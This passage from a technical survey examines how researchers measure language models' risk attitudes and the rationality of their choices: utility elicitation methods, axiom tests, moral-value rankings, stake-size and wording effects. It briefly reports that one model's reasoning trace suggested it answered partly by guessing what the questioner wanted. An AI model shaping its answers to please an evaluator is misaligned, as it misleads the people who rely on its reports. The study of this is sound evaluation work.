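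3. Offer a new bet that pays the amount from step 1 if E happens and the amount from step 2 if it doesn't. If the agent finds this bet exactly as good as x if E and y if not, z is the midpoint.

The procedure assumes that the agent gives E some fixed weight ρ when E pays the better prize, and values a bet at

V(x if E, y if not) = ρ·u(x) + (1 − ρ)·u(y).

The bet in step 3 then has value ρ²·u(x) + 2ρ(1 − ρ)·u(z) + (1 − ρ)²·u(y). Setting this equal to ρ·u(x) + (1 − ρ)·u(y) and dividing by ρ(1 − ρ) gives 2u(z) = u(x) + u(y), whatever ρ is.

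The table shows the certainty equivalents of an agent whose utility is √x, with a candidate midpoint of $25 between $0 and $100. The agent gives event E a weight of 0.4 and event F a weight of 0.2.

| Bet | On event E | On event F |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or $0 | $16 | $4 |
| $100 or $25 | $49 | $36 |
| $25 or $0 | $4 | $1 |
| The two previous answers as prizes | $16 | $4 |

In both columns, the last bet is exactly as good as the first, so $25 is the midpoint with either event. If we took the certainty equivalent of the first bet as the midpoint, as in repeated halving, we would get $16 with one event and $4 with the other.

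The same answers also show how much weight the agent gives each event. Once we know that $16 has a utility of 4 and $100 a utility of 10, the first bet gives E a weight of 4/10. The same calculation gives F a weight of 2/10. The events change only the weights, so Chateauneuf and colleagues can identify an agent's utility function without knowing its beliefs. The weights may also reflect probability weighting or a dislike of unknown odds, so they aren't necessarily the agent's probabilities. For example, an agent might give a weight of 0.4 to an event and 0.4 to its opposite.

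Ghirardato and Pennesi give an example in which the method fails. The agent's utility is linear, but the weight it puts on event E is 0.3 when the better prize is 5 or less and 0.28 when it is 6. The midpoint of 2 and 6 should be 4, but measuring it with bets on E gives 3.84. Bets on another event with a constant weight would give 4. Because the two events give different midpoints, the agent is not betting consistent. The difference is 4% of the midpoint, so a price list with steps of a whole token would miss it.

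The tradeoff method offers a simpler version of the test. Suppose it has produced amounts x₀, x₁ and x₂ that are equally spaced in utility, using one event. The experimenter then switches to another event F, keeps the lower reference amount r, and finds a new higher reference amount R that makes (x₁ if F, r if not) as good as (x₀ if F, R if not). If x₁ is still the midpoint, (x₂ if F, r if not) should be as good as (x₁ if F, R if not). For a language model, one event could be a coin toss and the other a change in the weather.

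### Testing the axioms with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms before fitting utilities. They compared several families of models with and without "thinking", meaning text in which the model reasons before it answers. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Each axiom had its own test:

- For completeness, they asked each question in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it said it could not decide or if its choice depended on the order.
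- For transitivity, they asked for all three comparisons among sets of three options. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting a person die, and telling the truth with the same deadly result.
- For continuity, they offered $20 or a lottery on $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model should switch only once.
- For independence, they compared a choice between two lotteries with the same choice after mixing a third lottery into both.

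The score was the proportion of cases that satisfied the axiom. Violations were widespread among the models that answered directly, and the thinking models scored consistently higher. Tak and colleagues concluded that models that answer directly often fail even basic requirements of rationality, so they estimated utilities only for thinking models, chiefly Qwen3-4B. When they steered that model towards an emotion, through the prompt or by changing its internal activations, its score fell modestly, and stronger steering lowered it further.

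The scores do not measure exactly what the names of the axioms suggest. A model that always answers "A" fails this completeness test, even though it makes a choice every time. In Buchanan and Foster's study, the same behaviour would have scored perfectly on completeness and poorly on reflexivity.

The continuity and independence prompts also told the model to maximise its monetary gain. For the lottery on $30 and $10, this means switching at 50%, where the expected value reaches $20. A model can therefore switch once by following the instruction, without having stable preferences of its own. If it switches several times, it has failed to follow the instruction or made an arithmetic error.

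Their example for independence is even easier. The agent chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Any agent that prefers more money should take the first option, even if it weights probabilities in the way that produces Allais's paradox. Passing such questions doesn't show that a utility measured at one probability will hold at another.

One reasoning trace also raises doubts about what the answers mean. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B reasoned at length that it can't receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably correct. It then answered "B", the larger amount. This answer satisfies the axioms, but it seems to come at least partly from guessing what the questioner wanted.

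### Rankings of moral values

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a harder test of transitivity. Each prompt briefly described two situations and asked the model which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven moral principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. Comparing every principle with every other takes 21 questions. The researchers asked these questions with six groups of situations, from the most to the least severe, and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models.

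The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, which removes sampling noise. They then tested each set in three ways:

- Does one ranking agree with the model's choice at least 50% of the time in every pair? This was true of 36 of the 60 sets.
- Does one ranking agree with it at least 90% of the time in every pair? This was true of 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
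- Could the model be drawing a ranking at random from a mixture of rankings? This was true of 13 sets.

For any three principles, the mixture test requires that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

For example, a model that always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time, passes the 50% test but fails the mixture test, because the left side is 1.5. The random mixture of three rankings described earlier passes the mixture test but fails the 50% test.

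The 36 sets that fit a single ranking, 60% of the total, are far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random between the two sides of each of the 21 pairs, its choices would fit a single ranking about once in 400 sets. But reversing the order of the two situations changed either the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

Averaging hid much of this instability. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test on average although none of its 12 sets did. A small example shows how this can happen:

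| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Both sets contain a cycle and fail the mixture test, but the average fits the ranking x-y-z and passes.

Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact. That seems right when the sets contain different situations, since the model's ranking may differ between them. It is less clear when the average is over the two orders of presentation, since averaging can cancel a preference for whichever option comes first and recover a stable ranking. An experimenter can't tell which has happened from the averaged data alone, and so should test each order separately before combining them.

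The averaged rankings may also reflect severity more than moral principle. Violations of physical care came first and violations of loyalty last in all four, and people in every group had rated the physical-care situations as more severe than the loyalty ones.

### Why the findings differ

Mazeika and colleagues reported far better results for their largest models, whose preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of triples. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises their work as showing that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms, but notes that later stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence, so the finding remains contested.

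Much of the difference could come from how the studies count violations. Seven options form 35 triples. If a model ranks the options perfectly except for one reversed choice between the first and third, only one triple is cyclic. A score based on triples would be 97%, but Wasson and colleagues would count the whole set as a failure. If 1% of triples are cyclic, up to 35% of such sets could fail. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, while Tak and colleagues count order effects as violations.

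The tasks also differ in difficulty. Three outcomes drawn from a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike are usually easy to rank. Wasson and colleagues grouped situations of similar severity, so more of their comparisons were close and easily reversed.

Consistency also depends on the model. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models, and Tak and colleagues found fewer violations when models used thinking. Reasoning can't explain the low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' study, which asked for only "A" or "B". Reasoning also doesn't guarantee consistency, since choices and prices still conflicted in almost a third of cases at the highest reasoning settings.

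These findings could all be true of the same model. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could give one model the same sets of close comparisons with and without reasoning, and report both the share of cyclic triples and the share of sets that fit one ranking.

### What passing a finite test guarantees

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences over every possible lottery, but an experiment covers only a limited number. Such data can't refute some of the theorem's axioms, such as continuity. If a model prefers a sure amount to a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, but prefers the lottery when the chance is 55%, continuity requires a probability in between at which the model is indifferent. No finite list of questions can prove that there isn't one.

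Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, recommends theorems designed for finite data. Each theorem states a condition that a set of answers satisfies if and only if some well-defined objective of a given kind could have produced them. Failing the condition therefore rules out every objective of that kind. If the answers pass, no further test of the same answers can reject them on grounds of rationality, though a test that includes new answers could.

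Bruno de Finetti's theorem applies this to beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, and will trade bets at these odds. It would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.10 on tickets that return exactly $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that none exists if and only if the stated chances fit a probability distribution. Andrews notes that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found language models vulnerable to both Dutch books and money pumps.

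A theorem by Sydney Afriat does the same for preferences between bundles of goods that an agent buys at different prices. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means no detectable contradiction. The test had limited power, however, because the questions involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which left limited room for contradictions.

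An agent could have coherent beliefs and coherent preferences and still fail to combine them. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that tests both together. The agent spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. Consider these two rounds:

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
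|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $2 | $1 | 3 | 1 |
| Round 2 | $1 | $1 | 2 | 4 |

The purchases pass Afriat's test. In round 2 the agent could have afforded its round 1 purchase, but its round 2 purchase would have cost $8 in round 1, when the agent had only $7. A utility function over bundles of claims can therefore explain both purchases.

Expected utility with a concave function of money can't explain them. Let π be the probability of rain and u′(x) the utility of a little more money when the agent has x. At the best purchase, an extra dollar spent on either claim must add the same expected utility. In round 1, this means that

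π·u′(3) / 2 = (1 − π)·u′(1).

Since u is concave, u′(3) is no larger than u′(1), so π must be at least twice 1 − π, which means the probability of rain is at least two thirds. In round 2, the same rule gives π·u′(2) = (1 − π)·u′(4), so the probability of rain is at most one half. Therefore, no single belief fits both rounds under any concave utility function.

The general condition extends this reasoning to any number of rounds and states. We list pairs of payoffs in which the first is larger than the second, such as 3 > 1 in round 1 and 4 > 2 in round 2. Each state and each round must appear equally often on the larger and the smaller side, so that beliefs and budgets cancel out. For each pair, we divide the price of the claim with the larger payoff by the price of the claim with the smaller one. The product of these ratios must not exceed 1 for every such list. In this example the product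 is (2/1) × (1/1) = 2, so the agent fails.

Andrews also proposes a score for how badly an agent fails. The score is the smallest threshold at which the answers pass if we ignore payoff differences below it. In this example, the answers pass only if we halve the larger payoff in each pair before comparing, so the score is 0.5 out of 1. He suggests using such scores in training as well as evaluation, since they can be computed without an outside source of correct answers. He found no published test of this kind on language models. The closest work he cites, by Yamin and colleagues, found that models' stated probabilities do not fully explain their choices.

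A failed test doesn't always mean that the model is flawed. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to an equally large bet with unknown odds. If a model prefers the known bet whichever side of the unknown bet wins, no probability for the unknown event can explain its choices, so it violates subjective expected utility. Andrews points out that some people would want an AI system to be cautious about unknown odds. Such a model could still pass the betting consistency test, which allows the weights of an event and its opposite to add up to less than 1.

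If the answers pass, many utility functions usually fit them. Well-chosen bets can separate a curved utility function from probability weighting, but no finite set of choices determines the utility function exactly. Suppose a model with no probability weighting chooses $45 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but chooses the gamble over $35. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, then $45 has utility above 0.5 and $35 has utility below 0.5, but the utility of $70 could be almost anything between 0.5 and 1.

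A published curve should therefore come with the range of curves that fit equally well. Andrews suggests examining the whole set of utilities and beliefs that fit the answers once a model has passed the tests.

He also stresses that a coherent objective can be terrible. A model could satisfy every condition in this section even if it assigned a 99% probability to rain in the Sahara tomorrow and invested its user's savings accordingly.

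## Checking the effect of stake size

A utility curve measured with lotteries on $0 to $100 gives no information about the model's utility for $1,000 or $1 million. An experimenter who wants to know how a model would handle a pension fund has to measure again with larger stakes. The model may well be more cautious at those stakes. If so, the experimenter has to decide whether its utility curve bends more at large amounts or whether no single curve fits its answers.

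### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues had six models choose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, with equal probability. The gambles' expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million, so the smallest paid $5 or $15 and the largest paid $5 million or $15 million. They paired each gamble with 41 sure amounts, spaced 2.5% of its expected value apart, and gave each model every choice 50 times. The model wrote out its reasoning, then accepted or rejected the sure amount.

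The table shows approximate risk premiums as percentages of the expected value. The last two columns give r, a measure of curvature explained in the next part.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | r at $10 | r at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |

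The other two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake, with no detectable trend.

The prompt included the expected value of each gamble, so the four cautious models turned down a gamble even though they had been given its average payoff. At the highest stake, Sonnet 5 would have given up about $2.4 million on average to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6 was perfectly risk-neutral in the token experiments, but its 8% premium at $10 million means it does not always maximise expected value. Including the expected value in the prompt may also explain why the two smaller models look so neutral.

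### Relative risk aversion

Economists usually compare caution across stakes with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r), or ln x when r = 1.

This is the power function from earlier sections with the exponent written as 1 − r. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, describes how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the amount grows. If the amount doubles, an extra dollar loses 24% of its value when r is 0.4, half when r is 1, and 73% when r is 1.9.

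For a gamble that pays 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value, the certainty equivalent as a share of the expected value is

CE / EV = ((0.5^(1−r) + 1.5^(1−r)) / 2)^(1/(1−r)).

With r = 0.75, the exponent 1 − r is 0.25. The two powers are 0.841 and 1.107, and their average is 0.974. Raising this to the fourth power gives a certainty equivalent of 89.9% of the expected value, so the premium is about 10%. With r = 1.9, the exponent is −0.9. The powers are 1.866 and 0.694, their average is 1.280, and the certainty equivalent is 76% of the expected value. The same calculation gives premiums of about 5% for r = 0.4, 8% for r = 0.6 and 15% for r = 1.1.

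For this gamble, the premium is approximately r/8, so one step on the list of sure amounts changes r by about 0.2. Smaller differences in r between models therefore mean little.

The stake drops out of the formula, so an agent with a constant r has the same percentage premium at $10 and at $10 million. The four cautious models' percentage premiums change with the stake, so a single value of r applied to the prizes can't describe any of them.

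We can convert any premium between zero and 50% into an r, so being able to do so is not evidence that the function describes the model. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many families of utility functions to the choices of six small open models. The best family differed from model to model and predicted between 60% and 94% of a model's held-out choices. They warn against interpreting the curve before checking the fit.

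### One curve or several

As mentioned in the first section, one utility curve can produce a premium that varies with the stakes. Suppose Sonnet 5's r rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in money, from 0.75 at $10 to 1.9 at $10 million:

r(x) = 0.75 + 0.192·log₁₀(x/10).

One utility function with exactly this property is

u(x) = Φ((log₁₀ x − 2.30) / 1.505),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the $10 gamble a certainty equivalent of $9.01 and the $10 million gamble one of $7.62 million, so it reproduces both premiums.

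Gambles like these may not be able to rule out a single utility function. If each expected value is ten times the last, the prizes run from $5 to $15, from $50 to $150, and so on. These ranges don't overlap, so we can always join the utility curves for each range into one. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that no experiment at a single stake can characterise these models' attitudes to risk. They are right, but this doesn't show that the models lack a cardinal utility.

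To test for one, the experimenter needs a gamble that spans small and large sums:

1. Convert the premium at each stake into an r.
2. Interpolate r between the stakes and build the joined curve.
3. Use the curve to predict the certainty equivalent of a gamble with one small and one large prize, such as an even chance of $100 or $10,000.
4. Offer the model this gamble, without printing its expected value.

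The prediction is only useful if other explanations of the premiums predict something else. One alternative is that the agent values every dollar equally but gives the better prize less weight as the stakes grow. Weights of 0.40 at $10 and 0.26 at $10 million would produce Sonnet 5's premiums. Interpolating between them gives a weight of 0.337 for a gamble on $100 or $10,000, which has an expected value of $5,050.

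| Assumption | Certainty equivalent of $100 or $10,000 |
|---|---|
| One curve with r rising from 0.75 to 1.9 | $730 |
| One curve with r = 0.75 throughout | $1,880 |
| One curve with r = 1.9 throughout | $210 |
| Straight utility line, with less weight on the better prize as stakes grow | $3,440 |
| Risk neutrality | $5,050 |

The first and fourth agents behave identically in the original experiment, but their answers here differ by a factor of almost five. Measurement error is unlikely to hide such a gap. If every premium were one step smaller than measured, the prediction from the joined curve would rise only to about $1,200.

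### Rabin's argument and unstated wealth

Matthew Rabin's argument against using curvature to explain caution over small sums starts with a person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility, winning $105 must add no more utility than losing $100 takes away. If her utility curve is also concave, an extra dollar is worth at least 4.8% less to her when she is $105 above her current wealth than when she is $100 below it.

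She refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so the same fall in the value of a dollar repeats with every $205 she gains. All possible winnings together are therefore worth less to her than $4,305 would be if each dollar kept its current value. As she loses money, the value of a dollar rises at the same rate. A loss of $3,075 outweighs any possible gain, so she must refuse an even chance of losing that much or winning a billion dollars. This bound is rough, and Rabin calculates that a loss of $2,000 is enough.

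Rabin's argument relies on the agent refusing the gamble at every level of wealth, but the prompt in the stakes experiment doesn't mention wealth. If a model treats the prizes as all the money it has, the $10 gamble can leave it with either $5 or $15, and a 5% premium is no more absurd than the same premium on $10 million. Rabin's argument therefore doesn't apply to these results as they stand.

It would apply if the caution persisted after the prompt stated a wealth. With $100,000 in the bank and r = 1.1, an agent should give up far less than a cent to avoid the $10 gamble. Suppose Claude Opus 5 still gave up 50 cents, whatever its wealth. The standard utility function for an agent whose caution doesn't depend on wealth is exponential. For such an agent to give up 50 cents, the value of an extra dollar must fall by 4% with each dollar gained. The agent would then have to refuse a bet with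 an even chance of losing $18 or winning any amount, however large. If a model showed this pattern, we would need to explain its caution by something other than the declining value of money.

Stating the model's wealth would also remove an ambiguity in the rising premiums. A constant r applied to total wealth makes the percentage premium rise with the stakes, because small gambles hardly change the total. For GPT-5.6, a constant r of 0.6 fits the premiums at the smallest and largest stakes with an assumed wealth of, say, $10,000. For Sonnet 5, a constant r of 1.9 fits both premiums only if the assumed wealth is about $14. But with so little wealth, the premium would reach almost 24% by $1,000, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive rise. So we can check this explanation against the premiums at intermediate stakes without a new experiment.

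### Changing the spread as well

The gambles in the stakes experiment all had the same relative spread. Mikaelson and colleagues varied both stake and spread in a second experiment, the anchor study. It used bare even-odds gambles in dollars, with no story, recipient or consequence. The expected value was $4, $20, $100 or $200, and the two prizes lay 15%, 40%, 70% or 100% above and below it. They then fitted a surface to each model's sixteen results to predict its answer to a bare gamble of any stake and spread within the ranges tested. This surface is the "anchor", a baseline for measuring what a realistic scenario adds.

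The table shows the certainty equivalents for the narrowest and widest gambles, scaled so that the lower prize is 0 and the higher prize is 1. Qwen3-8B is missing because it gave no usable answers at these four points.

| Model | $3.40 or $4.60 | $0 or $8 | $170 or $230 | $0 or $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
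| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.457 | 0.462 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.478 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.435 | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.413 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.396 | 0.425 | 0.362 | 0.308 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.386 | 0.402 | 0.346 | 0.342 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.193 | 0.162 |

GPT-5.6 and Gemini are just below 0.5 everywhere because they switch at the first step below the expected value, much as risk-neutral models scored 9.5 in the token experiment. Their caution in the stakes experiment must therefore come from stakes above $200 or from the different prompt. Llama became more cautious here as the stakes rose, although it was neutral up to $10 million in the stakes experiment. Sonnet 5 had a premium of 10% at $10 in that experiment, but its positions here imply about 3% for a gamble of the same size and spread. So even the direction of a stake effect can depend on how the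 experimenter asks the question.

The last three models' answers also differ from what a smooth utility curve predicts. With such a curve, the position approaches 0.5 as the spread shrinks. For small spreads it is about 0.5 − r·s/4, where r is relative risk aversion and s is the distance from the expected value to either prize, as a share of the expected value. But GLM's position at $4 is almost the same for the narrow gamble as for the wide one, which implies an r of about 4.7 for the narrow gamble and 0.35 for the wide one.

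Rabin's reasoning shows that a more flexible concave curve doesn't help. GLM was indifferent between about $3.80 and an even chance of $3.40 or $4.60. The 40 cents below $3.80 were therefore worth as much as the 80 cents above it, so an extra dollar is worth at most about half as much at $4.60 as at $3.40. GLM's positions get lower as the stakes rise. If the narrow gambles between $4 and $200 follow this trend, the value of an extra dollar at least halves each time the amount grows by 35%.

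Let one unit be the value of an extra dollar at $3.40. Adding up the shrinking values shows that everything between $4.60 and $400 is worth at most 2.53 units, while the first $3.40 is worth at least 3.40 units. The certainty equivalent of a gamble on $0 or $400 would therefore have to be below $4.60, but GLM's was about $65. This contradiction remains whatever wealth the model assumes, as long as it assumes the same wealth in every question.

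GLM behaves more like an agent that gives the better prize a weight of about a third at $4 and less than a fifth at $200. Ordinary probability weighting doesn't produce this either, because its weights depend on the probabilities and not on the amounts. The tradeoff method could also fail for such a model, because a weight that changes with the stakes would not cancel out.

Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the gambles with expected values of 100 and 200, using tokens instead of dollars. For six of the eight models in the table, including GLM, the results agreed with those in dollars. Kimi and Llama were closer to risk neutral with tokens. GLM's caution at 200 is therefore not specific to money, and may be a response to the size of the number.

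### Why caution might grow with the stakes

People's caution also grows with the stakes, at least when the money is real. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people a menu of paired lotteries and inferred their risk aversion from the point where they switched to the riskier one. Multiplying payoffs of a few dollars by 20, 50 or 90 made people sharply more risk-averse when the researchers paid the larger sums in cash, but made little difference when those sums were hypothetical. Holt and Laury note that Kachelmeier and Shehata also found in 1992 that people sought less risk when the prizes were larger.

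A single utility function reproduced the pattern in the cash choices. It is called power-expo because it combines a power function with an exponential one:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−α·x^(1−r))) / α.

The utility function's relative risk aversion is r + α·(1 − r)·x^(1−r), which rises with x when α is positive and r is below 1. Its absolute risk aversion falls as x rises, so a person takes a bet of fixed size more readily as she gets richer. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues, in a comment with the same main title, point out that the finding implies that popular utility functions that don't allow for stake effects are misspecified. Here too, the usual response to a stake effect was to keep the idea of a utility function and change the shape of the curve.

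The comment also pointed out that subjects had made low-stakes choices before the high-stakes ones, which could have biased their later answers. Holt and Laury (2005) accepted the criticism and ran a new experiment without order effects.

Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the four frontier models respond to the stakes and the two smaller ones don't. One of their suggestions is that the frontier models reproduce human behaviour from their training data. If so, they behave like people who were paid, even though the models' stakes were hypothetical and hypothetical stakes hardly affected people. However, the human experiment raised the payoffs at most ninetyfold, to several hundred dollars, while the models' payoffs increased a millionfold. Models may also have learned from financial advice, which recommends more care with larger sums.

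They also suggest that post-training, which makes a model helpful and safe, teaches it to be more careful when more is at stake. An experimenter could test this by running the same gambles on an open model before and after post-training. The comparison may be difficult, because Wang and colleagues could predict only 70% and 75% of the choices of the two general-purpose models without post-training. A difference in r would mean little if the curve fits one version badly.

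### Multiplying the payoffs of a game

Game theory offers a test in which, under certain assumptions, scaling the stakes should have no effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Multiplying all the utilities in the game by ten changes only their unit, so it should not affect how anyone plays.

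Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 games of ten rounds, each between two copies of the same model. The players had to minimise a total penalty. In each round, both received 2 penalty points if they cooperated and 6 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

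Every model's average cooperation rate changed with the factor. It ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20, from 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, and from 68% to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 235B varied by less than ten percentage points. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with three factors, in which GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank and Mistral Large defected less.

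The theoretical prediction is about multiplying utilities, but the researchers multiplied the stated penalties. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction holds only if the player cares about nothing but the penalties and is unaffected by how they are written. Play could stay the same even if utility is not linear in the penalty. For example, if disutility is a power function of the penalty, multiplying every penalty by ten multiplies every disutility by the same constant. With other curves, the scale of the penalties could affect how a player weighs a sure gain now against uncertain cooperation later.

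Curvature is unlikely to explain the details, though. Most of the change occurred at factors of 1 and below, where many penalties are decimals such as 0.02 and 0.06. The prompts also described each player as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest factors, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. The difference for Gemini was 46 points, but at larger factors it cooperated 22 points more when described as cooperative. No utility function for penalties explains why the effect of the description would reverse as the penalties get smaller.

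Han and colleagues list four explanations that their design can't separate:

- The story and the persona do not grow with the penalties, so their relative influence changes.
- Numbers below 1 are rarer as payoffs, and the model splits them into tokens differently.
- Each developer's training after pre-training leaves its own pattern.
- The models learned a distorted version of the human response to stakes.

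A model may also simply misread the task. Huynh and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when it played in Vietnamese with penalties a tenth of the usual size.

The same doubt applies to the dollar gambles. At an expected value of $10, the sure amounts include $9.75 and $10.25, while at $10 million they are whole numbers with many zeros. An experimenter can separate the effect of the stake from that of the notation by writing the same sums in different units. The $10 gamble becomes a gamble on 500 or 1,500 cents, and the $10 million gamble becomes a gamble on 5 or 15 units of a currency, each worth $1 million. The experimenter can use the premium to fit a utility curve for money if it depends on the value of the prizes, but not if it rises because of how the numbers are written.

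## Checking the effect of wording, order and context

An experimenter should test changes to the wording or order of the options, such as listing the gamble first, and changes to the outcome, such as giving the winnings to someone else. Only a shift caused by wording or order counts as measurement error, because those changes leave the bet the same.

### Order, format and paraphrase

Mikaelson and colleagues changed the prompt for their lottery on 20 or 0 tokens in six ways:

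- Order: the sure amount or the gamble comes first.
- Answer format: the model picks a letter, fills in a structured data format, or answers freely.
- Presentation: the model sees one sure amount per call, or all eleven together.
- Reasoning: the model explains its thinking before it answers, or only answers.
- Wording: 37 versions by their count, although the appendix describes only 31. One replaces "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", another puts the options in a table, and others use legal jargon or the style of a detective novel.
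- Added sentences: 31 versions, counting the one with no addition. Examples are "It is a Tuesday" and a remark that most people choose the certain amount.

The table gives the results for four frontier models, in tokens. The "Repetition" column shows standard deviations, and the other columns show the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. In every column, a larger number means a less stable model. For wording and added sentences, the researchers left out a fifth of the versions to limit the effect of outliers. They didn't vary reasoning for these models because some of them can't run without it.

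| Model | Presentation | Order | Added sentences | Wording | Answer format | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.907 | 0.860 | 0.431 | 0.312 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.002 |

The paper's text describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable than the other three, but the numbers show that it is the least stable.

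Chance can't explain the shifts in Opus 5's answers. The researchers calculate the repetition figure by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of repetitions, so with 50 repetitions, a figure of 0.312 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.04 tokens for a whole price list. The order effect of 0.95 tokens is about fifteen times the standard error of a difference between two lists.

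The order effect is also as large as the caution the lottery is meant to measure. Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when the researchers balanced the two orders, which is a risk premium of 0.90. If the order effect is split evenly around that average, the model would score about 8.6 in one order and 9.6 in the other, and 9.6 is what a risk-neutral model scores on this list. If the researchers had used only one order, they could therefore have classified Opus 5 as either cautious or neutral, depending on which order they chose. Order can also affect which calls a model refuses, and it shifts the logits of models that answer with a single token.

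The zeros for the other models only show that the switch stayed in the same one-token gap, so their indifference points could still have moved by several tenths of a token.

Some of the variants also change more than the wording. Two of the "wording" versions add "YOUR goal is to maximize YOUR Tokens", which is an instruction. Some of the added sentences make the tokens worth compute credits or a donation to charity, and others say the tokens are useless. An agent with stable preferences could treat these as different bets. Mikaelson and colleagues report one range for all the added sentences, so we can't tell how much of Opus 5's 0.907 comes from irrelevant remarks like "It is a Tuesday". Experimenters should report results for the irrelevant sentences separately.

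### Why newer models are steadier

The researchers ran the first four changes on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. The answers became less sensitive to these changes with almost every generation, and they varied less in larger models than in smaller ones. The models also became more risk-neutral. The full-size model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models' certainty equivalents did not rise steadily. The smallest model's fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, but all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality by GPT-5.6.

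Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends come from newer models' growing reliance on expected-value calculations, as mentioned in the first section.

Their first piece of evidence is that older models moved towards neutrality when they could write out their reasoning, and also when they saw all the sure amounts together. Both changes make the calculation easier. The reasoning result is more convincing, because a model that sees the whole list can also reach the neutral answer by picking the middle amount.

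*Mind the (DH) Gap!* supports the explanation with different models and gambles. It compared twenty models from 2025 and earlier and found they fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected value, and the order of the options hardly affected them. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and were sensitive to order. Comparisons between pairs of open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while a related model trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

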